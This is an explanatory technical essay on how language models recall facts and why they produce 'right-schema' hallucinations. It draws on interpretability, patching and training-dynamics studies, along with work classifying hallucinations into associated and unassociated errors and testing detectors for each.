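1. The model knows the first player well, and the name adds 4 to "basketball" and 3 to "NBA".
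2. The model has never come across the second player, and the name adds nothing.
3. The training data mention the third player mostly alongside footballers, and the name adds 4 to "football" and 1 to "basketball".

Adding up the logits and applying the softmax gives these probabilities:

| Player | Football | Basketball | Tennis | NBA | Any sport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2.8% | 93.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% | 98.3% |
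| Unknown | 44.6% | 27.0% | 27.0% | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| Misleading association | 96.0% | 2.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |

For the known player, the subject's contribution alone would give "basketball" 71% and "NBA" 26%. The relation adds nothing to "NBA", so combining the two contributions leaves "NBA" with less than 2% and gives "basketball" 94%, well above what either contribution would give it alone.

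"Football" is the most likely answer for both of the other players, but for different reasons. For the unknown player, this is only because the relation makes "football" slightly more likely, and any other unknown athlete would get the same answer, so the error is an unassociated hallucination. For the third player, the error comes from what the model has stored about the subject, so it is an associated hallucination. The model also gives this wrong answer a higher probability than it gives the right answer for the known player.

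The probability of naming a sport is nearly the same in all three cases and is lowest when the answer is correct, so it would be useless for detecting the errors.

Some cases fall between the first two. Because the relation favours "football" over "basketball" by 0.5, the subject must add more than 0.5 extra to "basketball" for it to overtake "football". If the model had stored only a weak association between the player and basketball, and the name added 0.4 to "basketball", the most likely answer would still be "football", even though everything the model had stored about the player was true.

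### Naming a capital or a sport in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for such pathways in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, the method from *Circuit Tracing*. This method replaces the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable network that represents their computation as features, then graphs which features increase or decrease which others. Because the replacement is only approximate, Lindsey and colleagues then changed the corresponding features in Haiku itself to see whether the output changed as expected.

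One of Lindsey and colleagues' prompts is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, the word "capital" activates a group of features that they label "say a capital", "Dallas" activates a group for Texas, and both groups promote "Austin". Suppressing the Dallas features made Haiku name the capitals of other states and left the "say a capital" features mostly unaffected. Suppressing the "say a capital" features led to completions that weren't capitals, and suppressing the features for the word "capital" left the Texas features mostly unchanged. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

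These interventions demonstrate the separation well because each changed one part of the answer and left the other mostly unchanged. The first also produced right-schema errors, but it did so by removing information that the model had, so we can't infer from this how often errors arise this way without interference.

Sports questions come closer to a natural error. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. Although Haiku did not recognise the name, features related to sports still activated features that push it to name a sport. In the chat format, a default tendency to decline outweighed this "say a sport" pathway, but when Haiku continued the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "Pickleball". This resembles the unknown player in the invented example, where the relation supplies a category and the subject gives little or no help in choosing an answer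 within it.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter. The cases therefore show that the pathways exist in Haiku, but not how common they are.

### When the relation and the subject take control

If category and identity have partly separate sources, they might also take effect at different depths. Agarwal's patching experiments found that the relation determines the output before the entity does, and they give a measure of the gap. "Entity" here means whatever the relation applies to, such as "cat" in "The plural of cat is". The experiments cover four models with between about 3 and 8 billion parameters and eight families of prompts. Three families ask for facts (capitals, official languages and chemical symbols), and the other five ask for word forms or opposites, such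 as the past tense of a verb.

Two measurements define the gap, and both involve patching a state from another prompt into the final-token position of "The capital of France is". *Relation transfer* succeeds if a state from the prompt about the language of France changes the output to "French". *Entity transfer* succeeds if a state from the prompt about the capital of Japan changes the output to "Tokyo".

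Agarwal repeated this at every other layer. The *onset* is the first tested layer where more than 40% of the transfers succeed, as long as the next tested layer also exceeds 40%.

| Model | Layers | Relation onset | Entity onset | Gap | Gap as share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 6 | 18 | 12 | 43% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 16 | 32 | 16 | 44% |
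| Phi-2 | 32 | 14 | 24 | 10 | 31% |

The relation thus takes control 10 to 16 layers before the entity does. This order held in every model at thresholds of 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, but the gap ranged from 4 to 20 layers. Most of that variation comes from the relation onset, because relation transfer rises gradually. The entity onset moved by at most two layers.

Relation transfer has an obvious weakness. "French" is the answer you would get by applying the new relation to France, but it is also the other prompt's own answer, which the patch might simply have copied. Agarwal therefore ran a *wrong-entity control*, using the state from the official language of Japan. If only the relation carries over, the output should still be "French". If the patch copies an answer, the output should be "Japanese". These are the results at the layer where relation-only transfer peaked:

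| Model | Peak layer | Relation only ("French") | Copied answer ("Japanese") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 82% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 79% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26 | 81% | 0% |
| Phi-2 | 20 | 86% | 11% |

So around the middle of the network, or somewhat later, the final position holds something close to "name the official language", without specifying which language. The peaks come 4 to 10 layers after the relation onsets in the first table but 4 to 6 layers before the entity onsets, so even this more conservative comparison supports the order.

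The relation and the entity also compete in the control, since the patched state differs from the original in both. Agarwal reports this competition as a separate experiment. The relation determines the output in the middle layers ("French"), and the entity determines it in the late layers ("Japanese"). The change happens at the entity onset in three models and two layers earlier in Llama-3-8B. The relation peaks at the same layers as in the control, but this adds little confirmation because both experiments use the same kind of patch.

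Agarwal concludes that information about the entity is present from the start but reaches the final position late. The evidence comes from comparing two ways of inserting Japan into the prompt about France. In the early and middle layers, replacing the state at the word "France" with the state at "Japan" changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while replacing the state at the final position changed it in about 2.4%. In the late layers this reversed, with the answer changing in 2–4% of cases for the word and 88–97% for the final position. The reversal came at the entity onset or within a few layers after it.

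At the earliest layers, this information may be little more than the entity's name. Replacing the state at "France" before the model has processed it is nearly the same as typing "Japan" instead, so the answer would change even if the model had not yet retrieved "Tokyo". The experiment does show that the final position depends on the subject's position until quite late in the network. A wrong city could therefore arise at the subject, in the transfer to the final position, or in both.

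As a further check, Agarwal computed directions that represent a change of relation or a change of entity and added them to the model's states. Random directions almost never produced the intended answer. In the middle layers, relation directions produced it in 62–77% of cases and entity directions in 1–25%. In the late layers, entity directions produced it in 43–95% of cases and relation directions in 41–76%, so the model can still use information about the relation after the entity has become the stronger influence.

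### Function vectors

A model can also pick up a relation from examples. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, showed that a few attention heads then carry a compact representation of the task, which works on new subjects. They extracted it as follows:

1. Give the model prompts with several example pairs, such as countries and their capitals, and record the average output of each head at the final position.
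2. Give it prompts in which the pairs are shuffled, so that the examples no longer show the task.
3. Insert the average output of one head at a time, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.
4. Take the heads with the largest effect across many tasks (ten in GPT-J) and add up their average outputs for the task in question.

The sum is the task's *function vector*. Todd and colleagues added it to the final position of prompts without any examples, about a third of the way through the network. Across six tasks, this raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of the largest Llama 2 model from 8.2% to 83.8%. With the country–capital vector, GPT-J continued "When you think of Netherlands," with "you think of Amsterdam". Without the vector, it wrote about tulips and cheese. The tests included only questions that the model could answer when given examples,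 so the accuracies measure how much of an existing ability the vector triggers.

The country–capital vector is an average over many prompts, so it doesn't represent any particular country. When Todd and colleagues converted it directly into tokens, the top five were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid". Much like a relation head's output, the vector encodes many answers of the right category but no information for choosing among them.

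But a function vector encodes more than a list of likely answers. Todd and colleagues built a substitute vector that matched the original's top 100 tokens, but it reached 58.1% accuracy on capitals, compared with 83.2% for the original. On translation into French, the substitute reached 4.8% and the original 44.7%. The original vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that later computation has to act on them. So the vector seems to specify what to do with the subject as well as what kind of word to produce.

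It is less clear that the specific heads matter. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) selects heads by how far their average output on a task differs from the output expected on ordinary text. On one language task, only two of its ten heads matched those the original method chose, but vectors built from either set performed comparably. Function vectors also may not work the same way in every model. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports no success so far in using them to make Gemma 3 perform tasks without examples.

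### Linear maps from subject to answer

Once the relation is fixed, how does the model get from the subject to the answer? For some relations, a simple formula comes close. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximate the whole computation as

o ≈ βWs + b

where s is the state at the subject's last token in some intermediate layer, and o is the final state from which the model predicts the answer. The matrix W and the vector b are specific to the relation, and β is a constant that corrects the scale. They estimated W and b from eight examples, by measuring how small changes in s affect o.

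The formula gave the same first token as GPT-J for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested, but failed badly on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods tested reproduced more than 6% of these answers. The formula tended to do worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies, perhaps because there are so many possible answers. Specially trained probes might do better. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the answer's output direction from the subject's state, and reached a mean reciprocal rank of up to 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films.

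W contains information about the answer's category as well as its identity, so the category can't be attributed only to b, the term that doesn't depend on the subject, and the identity only to Ws. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied linear maps for one relation to the subjects of others. The maps for the gender typically associated with an occupation, a university degree or a character trait were largely interchangeable, with about 65% accuracy in any combination. Maps for relations whose answers are countries were also partly interchangeable. Christ and colleagues conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "the country that goes with this", and mostly don't distinguish individual relations.

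If models themselves work like this, right-schema errors may have another source. A model asked for Marie Curie's birthplace might look up only "the city that goes with Marie Curie", and could easily arrive at Paris. The evidence is indirect, though, because Christ and colleagues trained the maps themselves, on models with 6 to 20 billion parameters, and a map can be coarser than the computation it approximates.

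In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber trained probes to tell which of five relations a sentence expresses, using what the attention heads add at the position just before the answer. The probes were right 90–91% of the time across four models. When the probes used only the part that each head drew from the subject's last token, accuracy fell to about 65%. Most of the usable information about the relation therefore comes from elsewhere in the prompt, as the additive account would predict. But 65% is still far above the 20% expected from guessing, so the subject's contribution also contains some information about the relation.

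The results also depend on the relation. In a harder test of Llama 3.1 8B with sixteen relations, the probes' combined measure of precision and recall was 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". The probes were less precise for relations with many possible answers and for those whose subjects and objects are often connected in other ways. "Constellation" narrows down the answer much more than "part of", so a clean separation in one relation may not carry over to another.

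### From correct answers to errors

Nearly all of this evidence comes from successful recall. Todd and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues restricted their main tests to questions the model could answer, Chughtai and colleagues required the right answer to be among the model's top ten predictions, and Agarwal did not study wrong answers. It is therefore partly a guess that the same separation holds in errors.

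The guess is better supported for the category than for the identity. In Pythia-2.8B, relation heads promote much the same answers whatever the subject is, so they presumably do so for subjects that the model doesn't know. Haiku's "say a sport" features also responded to an unknown name. It is less clear what happens to the subject's contribution, which could be missing, favour the wrong entity, or favour the right one too weakly to determine the answer.

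Hernandez and colleagues tried to induce wrong answers in GPT-J by putting false statements in the prompt. For instance, they wrote twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then started the sentence again. GPT-J gave the true answer in only 2% of 11,891 such prompts. But when they applied the linear map for the relation to the state at the last mention of "England", the true answer came first in 54% of cases and was among the top three in 71%. In many of these errors, the information that should have led to the true answer was still present at the subject, and something else determined the output. But these prompts contained the false answer. A model that answers "Kraków" instead of "Warsaw" without seeing "Kraków" in the prompt may not have the correct answer at the subject to recover.

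Additive recall can also produce answers in the wrong category. In the invented example, the known player's name alone would give "NBA" a 26% chance, and the relation's contribution lowers it to 2%. If that contribution were weak, the model might well name a league when asked for a sport, or might answer "Radium" when asked for Curie's birthplace. Because additive recall allows both kinds of error, depending on which contribution fails, it can't by itself be the distinct cause of right-schema errors.

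Applying direct logit attribution to wrong answers could help researchers distinguish between causes of right-schema errors. If the model calls a basketball player a footballer because it doesn't know the name, the subject's tokens should add almost nothing to the logit for "football". If a misleading association caused the error, those tokens should account for most of the lead "football" has over other answers.

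## Why training teaches categories before individual facts

A model learns by predicting the next token of its training text and adjusting its weights to lower its *loss*. For a single prediction, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A sentence about where Marie Curie was born can teach the model that cities follow words like "was born in" and that Warsaw follows them in Curie's case. The first pattern applies to everyone and the second only to Curie, so the model gets far more practice at predicting some city than at predicting Warsaw for Curie.

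In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied the two kinds of learning separately by training small models only on invented biographies. They made up 64,000 people, each with a unique three-part name and six attributes: date of birth, birthplace, university, field of study, employer and current city. The values came from fixed lists, such as 800 cities and 100 fields of study, and no attribute gave any clue to another. Each biography presented the attributes in random order, with one sentence for each, such as "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai". The name and the words that identify the attribute always came before the value.

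Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, the researchers used 20 in training and kept the other five for testing, so a model that had only memorised whole sentences would fail the test. The main model had 44 million parameters and was trained on about two million biographies, or 32 per person.

### The no-knowledge baseline

To tell whether a model has learned anything about individuals, we need to know how well it could do without that knowledge. The best possible model without it would know how common each value is for each attribute, but not who has which. Zucchet and colleagues call this model's loss the *no-knowledge baseline*, and it equals the entropy of the distribution of values. A model can get below the baseline only by learning something about particular people. For their lists of values, the baseline is about 6.8 nats per attribute (a nat is the unit of entropy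 when the logarithm is natural).

Suppose there are 100 possible birthplaces, all equally common and each a single token. A model that has learned no individual facts does best by giving each city a probability of 1%, for a loss of ln 100 ≈ 4.61 nats. It always names a city but picks the right one only 1% of the time, so all of its errors are right-schema errors. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4 nats. Learning the category therefore removes more than half of the loss before the model has learned anyone's birthplace.

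Now suppose that one city accounts for 20% of births and the other 99 share the rest equally. The baseline falls to about 4.18 nats, and the best guess for everyone is the big city. That guess is right 20% of the time, although the model has still learned nothing about any individual. Guesses drawn at random in proportion to each city's frequency would be right only 4.6% of the time.

Zucchet and colleagues found that training went through three phases:

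1. The loss quickly fell to the no-knowledge baseline, as the model learned which values go with which attribute.
2. The loss then stayed at the baseline for a long time, with accuracy close to zero.
3. Finally the loss fell below the baseline, and the model gradually learned which values belong to which person.

The researchers did not sort the wrong answers by category, but a model can hardly match the baseline without giving nearly all its probability to values of the right kind. Nearly all errors during the plateau should therefore be right-schema errors. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people. The same phases appeared with different learning rates and batch sizes, in models with 163 and 400 million parameters, and in a recurrent model.

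### What happens during the plateau

One possible explanation for the plateau is that the model must see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the person's birthplace stays the same. Another is that it has yet to develop the attention patterns that bring information about the name to the place where it predicts the answer. Zucchet and colleagues tested the latter with an experiment they call *attention patching*. Unlike activation patching, it changes the model throughout training:

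1. Train a reference model and save snapshots of it along the way.
2. Start training again from the same initial weights.
3. At every step, replace the new model's attention patterns with those that one snapshot produces on the same text.

In general, the new model learned faster with attention patterns from later snapshots, and most of the improvement came from snapshots taken during the plateau. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Borrowed attention patterns should not have helped this much if the model only needed to see each person more often.

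Attention patterns from very early snapshots, at steps 500 and 1,000, were worse than those of an untrained model. At that stage, the reference model attended mostly to the words that identify the attribute and little to the name. This is enough to reach the baseline, but it hinders learning about individuals. Training corrects what the model stores at a position only to the extent that the prediction drew on that position. If the model hardly attends to "James Frida Zhu" when it predicts "Shanghai", a wrong prediction hardly changes what it stores about Zhu. After these early steps, the reference model's attention to the name rose throughout the plateau.

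This comes close to the kind of evidence that would show that right-schema errors have their own cause, because changing one condition removed the stage in which the model had learned only categories. But that stage is temporary, and the model was trained on only one kind of text.

The plateau was also shorter when some people appeared more often than others in the training data, or when training began with only some of the people. With 128,000 people, a model that started on a subset ended with 94.92% accuracy. A model trained throughout on only 83,000 of them would have scored 63.26% over the whole population, so the gain did not come merely from having fewer people to learn.

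### Template knowledge and subject knowledge

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, also proved that something like this plateau occurs, at least in a very simple model. Their one-layer model with simplified attention passes through a stage where it predicts from the relation alone. If asked for the capital of France at that stage, it would name the capital of a random country. In a small run with four relations and eight possible answers to each, the loss started at ln 32 ≈ 3.47, stalled at ln 8 ≈ 2.08, and then fell to zero.

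The proof assumes many more subjects than relations, which is also true of the biographies. One pass through the 64,000 people contains 64,000 sentences about birthplaces and only six about Zhu.

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, explain the plateau by distinguishing the knowledge attached to template words, such as "native of", from the knowledge attached to the words of a name. In their one-layer model, each token s in the prompt adds to the logit of each answer o:

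logit(o) = sum over tokens s of z(s) × y(o, s)

Here y(o, s) is how strongly the token supports the answer, and z(s) is how much attention the token gets. Training moves y towards a value that depends on how often the token and the answer occur together. Template words are more frequent than any particular name, so their y reaches this value sooner. Wang and colleagues also proved that z increases as a token's associations get stronger. The model therefore learns the template words' associations early and then gives those words most of its attention, when it has barely begun to learn the associations for the words of the name.

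A 160-million-parameter model trained on invented biographies gave more similar answers to the same template during the plateau than at the end of training, which fits the explanation. The relation heads in Pythia-2.8B, which promote much the same answers whatever the subject, may be what remains of this early template knowledge after training.

Template words can also become too informative. When Wang and colleagues trained the model on only one biography per person, it predicted the first token of the value correctly 95.82% of the time on the training sentences but only 15.42% of the time on new wordings. With five biographies per person, the figures were 95.44% and 94.65%. In their explanation, when each person appears in only one wording, that wording helps identify the answer, so the model relies less on the name. A model can therefore complete a training sentence correctly and still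 get the same fact wrong when a question words it differently.

The theory does not explain how a model combines several tokens into a single concept, such as a person, an important gap that Wang and colleagues acknowledge. In their equation, the tokens "James", "Frida" and "Zhu" each contribute separately.

### Confident answers about people the model has never seen

Zucchet and colleagues also tested their model on 16,000 people who did not appear in training. A new person's birthplace could be any city on the list, so the model can do no better than predict the overall distribution, which gives the baseline loss. It did roughly this during the plateau. But soon afterward, as it began to learn about the people in its training data, its loss on the unseen people rose above the baseline.

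In the example with 100 equally common birthplaces, suppose the model gives 50% to Kraków for some unseen name and divides the rest equally among the other 99 cities. If the person is equally likely to come from any of the 100, the expected loss is about 5.24 nats, compared with 4.61 if the model had fallen back on the even base distribution. The accuracy is still 1% and the answer is still always a city, so the model's unjustified confidence is visible only in the probabilities.

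Zucchet and colleagues leave open which of the known people influence the model's confident answers about unseen ones. The influence could plausibly come through shared names. The names combine 900 first names, 900 middle names and 1,000 surnames, so an unseen James shares a first name with about 70 people in the training data, and what the model has stored about them may affect its answer. If so, the error would depend on stored information about somebody else, and would not fit neatly under either associated or unassociated hallucination.

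The model was still less confident about people who were absent from its training data than about those who were included. This suggests that its probabilities contain some information about whether a person appeared in training, even when its answer does not show it.

### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

After *pretraining*, the main stage of training, developers usually *fine-tune* a model on a smaller dataset, for instance to teach it to answer questions. Two groups examined what happens when this dataset contains facts the model has not already learned. According to Kalai and colleagues' summary, Gekhman and colleagues (2024) found that hallucinations can become rarer at first and then more common. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its fine-tuning data answered unfamiliar questions, a result that *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced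 Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reviews. If the data always answered unfamiliar questions about birthplaces with a definite place, the model would learn to name a place whether or not it knows the answer.

When Zucchet and colleagues later fine-tuned their model on new people, its recall of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed. A small feed-forward network without attention showed the same collapse, which suggests that the new facts overwrite stored associations but leave the attention patterns for recall in place. Such damage would probably produce right-schema errors, because the model could still identify that a question asks for a city but would no longer have the right city stored.

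The damage seems to come from new people, not rare ones. In another run, the model had seen 120,000 people only occasionally in pretraining and recalled about half their attributes. Fine-tuning on these people raised recall to nearly 70% without a similar collapse.

Mixing old material into the new data can greatly reduce forgetting. When Wang and colleagues further trained a half-billion-parameter model on 20,000 new people, its first-token accuracy on the original people fell from about 95% to 25.15%. When one old biography for each original person made up 10% of the mixture, that accuracy was 94.15%. In Zucchet and colleagues' experiments, old material helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

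*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) identifies interference between similar facts as a main cause of hallucinations from fine-tuning. The more a new fact's representation overlaps with that of a stored one, the more the model forgets. The paper proposes *self-distillation*, which penalises the model when its output probabilities drift during fine-tuning. This lets the model learn new facts while preventing most new errors about old ones. When the model doesn't need to learn new facts, freezing some of its parameters also reduces hallucinations.

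Fine-tuning may cause problems besides forgetting. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* also reviews evidence that it makes newly learned answers more likely in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned about several people from Lublin might wrongly say that somebody else is from there too.

### Facts that appear only once

The errors described so far come from unfinished or disrupted learning. Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-trained model can also be expected to get some facts wrong, even if its training data contain no errors. Their argument concerns *arbitrary facts*, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern that a model could use to work them out. If someone's birthday never appears in the training data, the model can't infer it from other people's birthdays.

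How many such questions will the model face? The *singleton rate* is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the data. It serves as an estimate of how often a new question will concern something the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If many people appear only once, there are probably many others who do not appear at all. For N training examples, Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99%,

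error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 / (number of wrong answers) − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so with a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and δ = 0, the error rate must be at least about 18%. Some model with δ = 0 can provably keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so in this case the singleton rate largely determines the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

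δ measures a kind of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model gives the answers to which it assigns fairly high probability and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because if δ were large, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would lower the loss. A model that always outputs "I don't know" avoids every error, but its δ is large.

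*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in simulations that hallucination rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Making the model less calibrated by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples cut hallucination by half in some cases.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, contrast one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, with recurring regularities such as grammar, which do not. The format of a birthday is presumably such a regularity, since the training data contain many examples of birthdays written as a day and a month. This contrast helps explain why a model can get the category right even when it gets the fact wrong.

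But the argument does not explain why models answer confidently about unseen people. A calibrated model could give each of the 365 dates the same small probability and would still nearly always be wrong when it picked one. The argument also does not apply to well-known facts such as Curie's birthplace. In an earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause hallucinations about facts that tend to appear more than once. They give references to books and articles as an example, so the made-up references that models are notorious for need a different explanation.

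### Do large models learn in the same order?

Invented biographies are much simpler than real text. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, whose proofs also use random facts, lists some of what such studies leave out, including correlated relations and very uneven frequencies. In real text, a Polish surname is a clue to a Polish birthplace, so a model that has learned nothing about a person can use the surname to guess better than it could from the overall distribution of cities. A guess like "Kraków" may then look as if the model had learned something about the person.

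Ordinary pretraining offers some evidence that models learn general patterns before individual facts. *LensLapse* (2026), a tool for inspecting saved stages of a model's training, shows a small model completing a line of code correctly by step 1,000 and idioms and grammatical agreement by steps 2,000–3,000, but "Tokyo" only at step 8,000 and "Washington" at step 32,000. However, the word that became more likely before "Tokyo" in the middle of training was "the", not another city, so the example does not show a stage at which the model had learned only the category. The three models compared are also small, with at most 160 million parameters.

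Real pretraining doesn't seem to have a single point after which the model knows its facts. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learn and forget facts throughout, and that they learned the largest share in the last 20,000 steps. Between two checkpoints, they learned some facts that appeared fewer than about ten times and forgot some that appeared more than a thousand times. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining. Each encounter slightly raised the probability the model gave a fact, and the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that models become able to recall a fact and to recognise it at different times, and that the order is the same across model families and sizes.

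A large model has therefore probably learned to use names long before it has learned about most of the people who have them. If so, many of its errors about obscure people should resemble the confident answers that Zucchet and colleagues saw after the plateau. But some errors don't fit this description. Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 each repeated a single Medicaid figure for many states, which looks more like the guess of a model that always names the most common city. To test how far larger models learn in the same order, researchers could take versions of one saved during training and measure how often each version answers with a city and how often those cities are correct.

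## Missing facts and misleading associations

Suppose a model completes "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland", and "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Both answers are cities but the wrong ones, so both are right-schema errors. A model that has stored almost nothing about Johnston can only guess her birthplace, whereas Obama's name often appears with Chicago in training data. The two errors resemble those for the unknown player and the misleadingly associated player in the sports example.

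The two prompts come from Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, who classify wrong answers by how much they depend on the subject. "Portland" would be an unassociated hallucination and "Chicago" an associated one. Both are only illustrations. The experiments themselves asked for people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, partly because a question about a location allows a city, a state or a country as the answer. (Their example of a correct answer is that Obama "studied in the city of Chicago", which is itself a right-schema error. Obama taught law in Chicago but did not study there.)

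### Measuring dependence on the subject

Cheang and colleagues labelled the answers of two open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, as follows:

1. Give the model 12,293 prompts such as "The name of the father of [subject] is", and compare each answer with Wikidata.
2. Run each prompt again while blocking attention to the subject's tokens, so that the model has to predict the answer without them.
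3. Measure how much this changes the probabilities of the next token.
4. Average the change over all correct answers. A wrong answer with a larger change than this average is an associated hallucination, and any other wrong answer is an unassociated one.

The measure in step 3 is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. For two distributions p and q, with H for entropy, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

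With logarithms to base 2, the divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no token in common. Suppose the model gives "Chicago" 90% and "New York" 10% for Obama, and blocking the name changes this to 30% and 70%. The divergence is about 0.30. If the model gives "Portland" 60% and "New York" 40% for Johnston, and blocking the name changes this to 50% each, the divergence is about 0.007. If the average divergence for correct answers were 0.2, "Chicago" would count as associated and "Portland" as unassociated.

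| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of errors | 16% | 14% |

These shares depend heavily on the threshold. Unless a few extreme values dominate the average, many correct answers must also fall below the threshold. So some "unassociated" errors probably depend on the subject about as much as many correct answers do. Blocking the name also removes clues in the name itself. A model that guesses a Spanish first name for the father of someone with a Spanish surname depends on the subject's tokens, even if it has stored nothing about that person.

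The labels also don't depend on the category of the answer. If a model gave "Democrat" as Obama's birth city, the error could easily count as associated, even though the answer has the wrong schema.

### How the two kinds of error differ inside the model

Apart from differences that follow from the labelling, associated and unassociated hallucinations differ most clearly in how well known their subjects are. Cheang and colleagues divided the subjects into three groups by monthly Wikipedia page views. For the least viewed subjects, 5% of LLaMA's answers were correct, 1% were associated hallucinations and 94% were unassociated hallucinations. For the most viewed, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%. Associated hallucinations therefore rose from about 1% of errors to 29%, still a minority. The researchers suggest that if people mostly ask about popular subjects, associated hallucinations could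 make up a substantial part of the errors they meet in practice.

The average length (*norm*) of the model's states at the subject's tokens is nearly the same for associated hallucinations and correct answers, but about 5% smaller for unassociated hallucinations in layers 10–15 of LLaMA. In early layers, the states for unassociated hallucinations also align less with the main directions of the MLP weights, as one would expect if the model had learned little about those subjects. The labelling doesn't use either measure, so this is separate evidence, although the 5% difference is small.

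Other results are less independent of the labels. The researchers corrupted the subject's states, blocked attention from the final-token position to the subject, and corrupted the states at the final position, each at different depths. All three interventions changed the output considerably for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and much less for unassociated ones. The researchers acknowledge that the attention result is expected, because they used attention to assign the labels, but they treat the other two as independent confirmation. This seems too generous for the subject's states. The final position can use those states only through attention, directly or via other positions, so if blocking that attention hardly changes the output, corrupting the states will usually not change it much either.

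The same problem partly affects the results on clustering and entropy. In early layers, the final-position states within each group have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical directions. By layer 25 this falls to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to about 0.5 for unassociated hallucinations. Unassociated hallucinations also have higher entropy, because the model spreads its probability over many names. Both results make sense if the model is predicting roughly what it would predict for anyone's father, and the labelling selects for such cases.

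The almost complete overlap between associated hallucinations and correct answers is more informative. On a scale where 1 means well-separated groups and 0 means overlapping ones, their separation at layer 25 is 0.002, compared with 0.397 between unassociated hallucinations and correct answers. The labelling guarantees that associated hallucinations depend strongly on the subject, but they could still differ from correct answers in some other way, such as a sign in the model's states that the answer is false. Any such difference has little effect on this measure.

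### Detecting the errors and training the model to refuse

Cheang and colleagues then tested how well existing kinds of detector separate each type of hallucination from correct answers. They trained three probes, on the model's state at the last token, on its states at the subject, and on its attention to the subject. They also used two simple scores, the probability of the answer and the popularity of the subject. These are the AUROCs:

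| Detector | LLaMA, associated | LLaMA, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Subject states | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Subject popularity | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Answer probability is no better than guessing at detecting associated hallucinations. A single AUROC for all of LLaMA's errors could hide this, because associated hallucinations make up only 16% of them and the overall figure would be about 0.80. Comparing five sampled answers to the same prompt did somewhat better on associated hallucinations, with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.84 for unassociated ones.

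Part of this gap also follows from the labelling. Every associated hallucination depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so a detector that measured only this dependence would miss it. The results therefore suggest that the detectors mostly measure how much the model draws on the subject, as the researchers also conclude. But the last-token probe's 0.69 is clearly above chance, so the model's states contain at least some further information about whether the answer is correct.

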